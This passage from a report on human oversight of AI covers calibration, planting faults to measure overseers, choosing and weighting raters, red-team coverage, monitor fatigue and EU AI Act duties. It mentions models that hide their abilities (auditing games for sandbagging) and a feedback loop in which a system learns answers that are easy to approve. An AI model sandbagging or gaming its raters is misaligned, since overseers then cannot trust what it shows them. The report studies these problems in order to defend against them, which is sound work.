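A chart of self-estimates against scores can show overconfidence that isn't there. Suppose every overseer in a large group catches 60 percent of faults in the long run and estimates their own rate correctly. On a test with 20 faults, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 46 percent and seem to overestimate themselves by 14 points, while the highest-scoring quarter will seem to underestimate themselves by as much. If researchers sorted people by their scores on one set of faults and measured overestimation on another, both groups would average 60 percent, matching their self-estimates.

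McIntosh and colleagues found that less skilled people overestimated their scores more, even with separate sets of puzzles (correlation −0.43). Separate sets remove only the effect of luck, so researchers studying insight still need a confidence rating for each verdict.

### Rare faults and suspicious overseers

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

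*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The shift was not significantly smaller among radiologists and airport security officers than among novices. It was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Such feedback could therefore make overseers miss more faults when faults are rare. However, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be inflated.

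A test in which 10 percent of outputs are faulty can therefore overstate the catch rate of people whose daily work contains 1 percent. If Dana's d′ stayed at 1.9 but she became cautious enough to reject only 1 percent of good outputs, her catch rate would fall from 60 to 33 percent. But at the real fault rate, a test needs 2,000 outputs to include 20 faults. An organisation can reach that number by spreading the seeded faults over months of ordinary work. Airports in many countries similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and retrain screeners who miss too many.

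Seeding can change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter and mixed in extra trials that contained known targets. The students then found more of the real targets. When they had to look for two letters and all the extra trials contained the same one, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Overseers who know about a seeding programme may similarly learn to find the kinds of fault the organisation usually plants. Their measured catch rate would then rise, even though they missed as many other faults as before.

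An organisation could announce that it plants faults, but keep their timing and number secret and vary their kinds. Hiding the programme itself is a poor solution, because overseers learn about it as soon as someone tells them their results. The organisation could also leave some kinds of fault out of all feedback and use them only for measurement.

### Unrealistic faults and disputed answers

An overseer's catch rate for planted errors applies only to errors of that kind. People tend to plant the kinds of errors that people make, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make different ones, which training on human approval may make especially hard to see. If so, crude planted errors would make overseers look better than they are. Overseers whose self-estimates also come from catching crude errors could then appear well calibrated on the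 test while being badly overconfident about real errors.

Organisations can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes the AI system really made. Even these are somewhat too easy to spot, because somebody has already found them. For monitors who look for deliberate sabotage, Gan and Gan suggest using the attacks researchers generate when testing methods for controlling untrusted AI.

Some overseers judge questions that have no agreed answer, such as which of two replies is more helpful. Researchers can restrict the test to cases on which a panel of experts agrees, but those are probably the easy cases. They could instead ask overseers what share of the panel would agree with them. If three of five experts agree, "60 percent" is a well-calibrated answer, even though nobody can say who is right. This measures how well overseers predict expert opinion, which could be wrong if the experts share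 a blind spot.

### When the AI gets better

An overseer's calibration can also change because the AI changes. Suppose a new model makes errors in 1 percent of outputs instead of 10, and Dana still catches 60 percent of them and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good outputs. In 200 outputs, she will now reject about one faulty output and ten good ones, so only 11 percent of her rejections will be right, compared with 57 percent before. If she still says "60 percent" when she rejects an output, she is very overconfident about her rejections, and slightly underconfident about her approvals, more than 99 percent of which are now right.

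The mixture of outputs Dana sees has changed, but her ability hasn't. Someone who tracked her over several years could easily attribute the change in her results to her growing familiarity with AI. Keeping the share of seeded faults constant across tests prevents this confusion. A better model may make subtler errors, however, so each test needs some new kinds of faults alongside the old ones to stay realistic.

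### A study of familiarity

To learn how familiarity affects calibration, researchers would have to give such tests to people who differ in their familiarity with AI, and measure each kind of familiarity separately. They should test AI knowledge with questions that have right answers and also collect self-ratings, since self-ratings barely agree with test scores. They should measure tool experience from software logs, which can also record how often people found out that an output was wrong. They should measure domain skill by having people look for a separate set of faults without AI help.

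Good measurements don't rule out that people who choose to use AI heavily were more confident from the start. Random assignment would solve this, but few programmers in 2026 have never used a coding agent, and METR found that many refuse to work without one. Researchers could instead randomise who gets a new tool first. To study lost skill, Gan and Gan propose rolling out a checking tool to teams in random order, so that every team eventually receives it, and testing how well people detect errors without it. The same design would also test for overconfidence if researchers asked people to estimate their catch rate and tested them both with and without the tool.

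Each person would take a test before the rollout and again every few months, and each test would contain new faults. The table shows how to interpret changes in their results compared with changes among people still waiting for the tool.

| Actual catch rate | Estimated catch rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Rises | Experience makes people overconfident |
| Falls | No change | People lose skill without noticing |
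| Falls | Falls as much | People lose skill and know it |
| Rises | Rises as much | People gain skill and know it |

The study would need hundreds of people, but each could be tested on far fewer faults. Suppose the true amount by which people overestimate their catch rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 150 people who have the tool, 150 who are waiting for it and 20 faults per person, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 6 points. Testing each person on 100 faults would lower the detectable effect only to about 5 points. If whole teams receive the tool together, the study would need more people, because members of a team tend to resemble one another.

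Within each group, researchers could also randomly assign half the people to a course on how AI systems fail and the other half to an equally long course on something else. They could then tell whether AI knowledge and tool experience have different effects, and whether the course keeps people who use the tool every day from becoming worse judges of their own oversight. They would have to keep testing people who stop using the tool or drop the course, and count them in their original groups. Otherwise the experienced group would increasingly consist of the people who liked the tool most.

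## Choosing, training and assigning raters, red-teamers and monitors

An organisation that needs overseers today has to decide whom to choose, how to prepare them and when someone else should recheck their work, without waiting for a long study of familiarity. The table lists the main options. "Supported" means at least one experiment linked the practice, or something very close to it, to better judgments. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect, and "untested" means nobody seems to have tried it in a study.

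| Overseers | Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Select for skill in the subject | Supported, with exceptions |
| Raters | Test applicants on a sample of the real work | Supported |
| Raters | Select individuals for measured calibration | Plausible |
| Raters | Weight verdicts by tested accuracy | Plausible |
| Raters | Mix heavy and light AI users | Untested |
| Red-teamers | Combine specialists, lay people and automated search | Plausible |
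| Red-teamers | Measure the search with planted flaws or a second team | Plausible |
| Red-teamers | Ask teams how much they think they missed | Untested |
| Monitors | Plant faults in ordinary work and report the misses | Supported |
| Monitors | Rotate monitors and limit sessions | Plausible |
| Monitors | Practise without AI | Plausible, with mixed results |
| Monitors | Recheck verdicts reached unusually fast | Plausible |

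### Whom to choose as raters

Domain skill is the best-supported basis for choosing overseers. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, and better Python programmers fixed more hidden faults, although a larger study of code assertions found no effect of expertise. The case for selecting on familiarity with AI is weaker. Experience with AI agents did not predict how many faults programmers fixed, and people's ratings of their own AI knowledge barely match their test scores. An employer who wants raters with AI knowledge should therefore test candidates for it.

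A test on a sample of the real work is better still, because it measures the skill the employer needs. Russell and colleagues found four of their five experts on AI-written text by starting with a test of just five difficult articles. But one of the experts later missed every disguised article by a newer model, so employers should repeat the test when the AI changes.

Selecting individuals because they are well calibrated is harder to justify. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI predictions, but measurements of how well a person judges their own accuracy vary a lot from day to day. An employer could reasonably turn down an applicant who is 95 percent sure of every verdict but right about 60 percent of the time. If two applicants' gaps between confidence and accuracy differ by only a few points, ranking them would mostly reward luck.

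Published research gives some idea of how teams choose people. Khan and colleagues chose their debate judges partly by how well they agreed with one another. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a safety system and asked applicants to describe themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters. *STAR* (2024) assigned people to judge a model's answers on topics that matched their expertise and demographic group, and added an arbitration step that used their written reasoning. These were research projects, so we can learn little from them about the much larger workforce whose ratings train commercial models. Developers and the companies that supply their raters could publish the share of planted errors their raters catch without naming anyone or revealing what the raters work on.

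Choosing raters who agree with one another is cheap, because nobody needs to know the right answers. But agreement can be high for a trivial reason. Suppose two raters each approve 95 percent of answers at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and here it is zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports this problem among AI judges that decide whether a model's answer is a failure. It also warns that with a single judge, nobody can tell whether leniency is hiding real failures or strictness is inflating their number. The same is true of a single human rater.

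### Combining raters' verdicts

Averaging over several raters helps most when the employer knows how good each one is. Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. With two possible verdicts, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is

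ln(p / (1 − p))

This weight is 2.20 for the first rater and 0.41 for each of the others, so the first rater always decides. If the employer used stated confidence instead of p, and the two weaker raters were 95 percent sure of everything, each of them would get a weight of 2.94. Together they would outvote the best rater, and accuracy would fall back to 79 percent.

A rater who gets 18 of 20 test items right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70 to 97 percent, so an employer who weights raters' judgments by their test scores should pull extreme weights towards the group's average. The weighting also relies on raters making independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they consult the same chatbot. The test should include enough faulty outputs to identify a rater who approves everything.

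Mixing heavy and light users of AI could make their mistakes more independent. If heavy users have learned the same habits of trust, they may all overlook the same errors, while a light user might stop to check. But a light user can't help much by voting. Suppose two heavy users are each right 80 percent of the time and always make the same mistakes, and a light user is right 70 percent of the time, independently of them. The heavy users win every vote, but the light user's disagreement is still useful for choosing which verdicts to recheck. The light user disagrees on 38 of every 100 verdicts, and those include 14 of the heavy users' 20 mistakes. Rechecking 38 verdicts at random would find about 8 mistakes.

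This adds a lot of work, since 24 of those 38 rechecks would only confirm that the heavy users were right. Real heavy users may also share fewer mistakes than assumed here. The experts in the study of AI-written articles tended to make different mistakes from one another, and people who did not use AI for writing did little better than guess on that task. An employer should therefore test a mixed panel on outputs with known answers before paying for one.

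Poor ratings can also damage the AI that overseers will judge next. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent, confident answers, and developers then train the system on those approvals. The system learns to produce answers that are easy to approve, which makes the next round of checking harder. They recommend auditing approvals against an independent measure of how well people checked. Developers could apply this to raters by excluding from the training data any batch in which raters missed most of the planted errors.

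### Expert and lay red-teamers

Red-teamers have to find failures themselves, so the skills they need depend on which failures matter. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red-teamers employed by developers have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can reveal real-world failures that expert red-teamers may not anticipate, for example in other cultural or linguistic settings. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that everyday users can find harms that audits miss, but that they often disagree and may rely on folk theories of how the system works.

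Lay people can learn red-teaming quickly. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tested AI systems for bias against groups they belonged to. Most had no success at first, but they improved fast after their first success. The work also increased their distress and lowered their regard for their own group, so organisations that recruit people for this task need to arrange psychological support before they start.

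No study seems to have given experts and lay people the same system, instructions and time, which a fair comparison would require. Experts would not necessarily do better on every task. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), for example, cites an experiment on ordinary software in which security professionals were no better than students at identifying vulnerabilities.

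Automated red-teaming has also outperformed experts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared an automated search with manual testing by experts, allowing both the same number of queries to one model. The automated search confirmed 47 vulnerabilities, 3.9 times the experts' rate, which implies that the experts found about 12. An equal number of queries favours software, because people tend to think longer about each one. Even so, someone who read only the experts' findings would have badly underestimated the number of flaws.

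What red-teamers find also depends on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods. Some organisers asked for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single risk. Some allowed thirty minutes and others two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. In simulated exercises with AI attackers, changing only the wording of the instructions affected how often attacks succeeded. The paper concludes that an organiser sets an exercise's coverage, knowingly or not, when writing the instructions. A team that conscientiously follows its instructions may feel that its search was complete even though the instructions left out whole kinds of harm.

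None of this research appears to have measured whether red-teamers knew how much they had missed. In research from 2022, Anthropic asked red-teamers how successful their attacks had been, and they rated attacks involving misinformation as more successful than those involving digital piracy. These ratings cover only the attacks people tried, so they don't show whether people thought other attacks would have worked.

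### What it means to find nothing

"We found nothing" tells a developer that a system is safe only if the team would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Let π be the chance, before the search, that the system has a serious flaw, and q the chance that the team would find it. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the flaw is there is

π(1 − q) / (π(1 − q) + 1 − π)

Suppose π, the probability of a dangerous flaw before testing, is 50 percent, and the team finds nothing. If the team had a 90 percent chance of finding such a flaw, the risk falls to 9 percent. If it had only a 30 percent chance, the risk is still 41 percent. A team that believes its chance was 90 percent when it was 30 percent will, in good faith, report a risk of 9 percent when it should report 41 percent.

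Experienced red-teamers may be especially likely to misjudge a model's safety as models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of AI attackers and AI targets. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers suggest that human red-teamers, whose abilities don't improve with each new model, may also become ineffective. Someone who found many flaws in older models and none in the latest could conclude that the latest is safer, when it has only become too hard for them to test.

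A developer can estimate q by planting flaws. It could train ten unwanted behaviours into a copy of the system, let the team search as usual, and ask the team what share of the flaws it thinks it found before revealing the answer. If the team found six, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 83 percent. Even that wide range would show that a team was overconfident if it believed it had found nearly everything.

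Researchers have run exercises of this kind, called auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team examined ten models to find any that deliberately hid their abilities. The researchers say that one team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and that the team couldn't repeat the game because it would already know the answers. To estimate that rate, a developer would need several teams, or several flaws in each model.

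Comparing two independent teams is cheaper, since nobody has to plant anything. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so it seems to find about 60 percent of the flaws. Its 12 would then be 60 percent of a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two teams found 16 between them, so about four remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

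The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Two teams with the same instructions will also miss the same kinds of harm, so the developer should recruit them from different backgrounds and give them different instructions. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate, and the developer needs to plant flaws.

### Assigning monitors

Monitors rarely see a real fault, so planting known faults in their ordinary work should help them find more, as extra targets did for the students in the experiment with probe trials. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving monitors a break, a change of task or retraining after they miss a fault. A single miss is weak evidence of someone's ability, so a break is a more sensible response than retraining.

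Rotating monitors through shorter sessions is another way to limit fatigue, and it might prevent much of the decline in attention seen in the test Anthropic commissioned. But even the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about five times in six, so a team that relied on rotation alone would still miss most such commands.

Practice without AI should help monitors keep the domain skill they need, but the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still did some examinations without AI, so unaided work alone may not be enough. Managers should measure performance during practice sessions rather than just require attendance.

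Monitors also need to be free to reject work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee work from which they benefit. A developer facing a deadline has a reason to approve the agent's code, however well she understands her own biases. The job can also be too broad for one person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who correct single outputs in real time, those who look for problems across many cases, and those who enforce legal or contractual duties. For example, a radiologist can correct one report, but someone who sees a month of reports is more likely to notice that a tool has started to miss small bleeds.

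### Rechecking fast verdicts

Organisations often let overseers decide when to ask for a second opinion. This works only if overseers doubt their wrong verdicts, and in the study of hidden faults they mostly did not. The time they spent on a task was a better indicator of whether their verdict was wrong than their confidence was.

A monitoring team could send a second reviewer the fastest tenth of each person's approvals, measured against that person's usual time for outputs of similar length and complexity. This adjustment is needed because experts are fast and some outputs are plainly harmless. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. In a simple trial, the team could plant faults in some outputs and count how many of the missed ones the second reviewer catches under this rule, compared with rechecking an equal number of low-confidence approvals. The team should also recheck some verdicts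 at random, because an overseer can spend a long time looking for the wrong thing.

Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for similar signs in people's long-term behaviour, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that stop taking longer when the agent's work gets more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff. People who know that the software times them could also leave a page open while they read their email, which would make long review times meaningless. The rule will probably last longer if a fast approval leads only to a second look and never counts against the reviewer.

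### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight that affect how organisations choose and prepare overseers. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education and asylum decisions and safety components of some products. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that provide these systems must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, to override it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

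The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left these oversight duties unchanged but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and users of AI previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller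 firms in particular.

The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A person could meet this definition without ever finding an error in an AI system's output.

### Awareness, literacy and tested performance

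Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that awareness of it is a workable legal standard, because awareness is a state of mind and a court would struggle to prove that an overseer lacked it. A single bad decision rarely shows bias, so lawyers would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for signs of inattention in the timing of an overseer's approvals. Providers control the system's design but not the overseer's workload or training, which can matter just as much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just add a warning to the instructions, which they think shouldn't satisfy the law because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

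The experiments support Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about warnings. The doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice, and the Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's mistakes mainly rejected more of its right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier also foresee this kind of overcorrection, and note that a provider worried about Article 14 might design its system to encourage it. This would harm people whose applications an overseer then wrongly refuses.

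*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, adds that awareness of automation bias may get harder to maintain as systems improve and people trust them more. An overseer who took a course two years ago may remember what automation bias is but see no reason to suspect it in herself.

However, overseers may do worse without training. Kahn and colleagues' report on automation bias describes drivers who learned about driver-assistance systems only by using them. Misuse or misunderstanding can begin after just a few drives, and a little familiarity can make people overconfident in the technology. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts, drivers received a software update and an optional summary, but no training or test. The US road safety regulator had earlier found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently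 played a part.

This is a good reason to train people, but not to accept training as proof of competence. The same report quotes an email in which Tesla's then president admitted to missing motorway exits because he was so absorbed in emails and calls while Autopilot drove. He presumably knew more than most drivers about what the system could do. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding. A seeded-fault test would go further by measuring what people do with that understanding.

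Such a test can't cover everything the law requires overseers to protect. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider counts a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. An overseer who lets the result stand has broken the provider's rule, but EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. If lawyers can't agree on the right verdict, the overseer's decision can't be scored as correct or incorrect.

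Many high-risk decisions have checkable parts, such as whether a tool read an applicant's qualifications correctly. For those, an organisation could show its overseers' competence with the results of regular tests, including the share of faults they caught, the false alarms they raised and their own estimates of both. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies now tend to point to an organisational chart instead. A small firm may not be able to afford its own test, but a trade association could prepare one set of faulty outputs for all its members. The results would apply less closely to each firm's system, and the association would have to replace the faults often enough that overseers did not memorise them.
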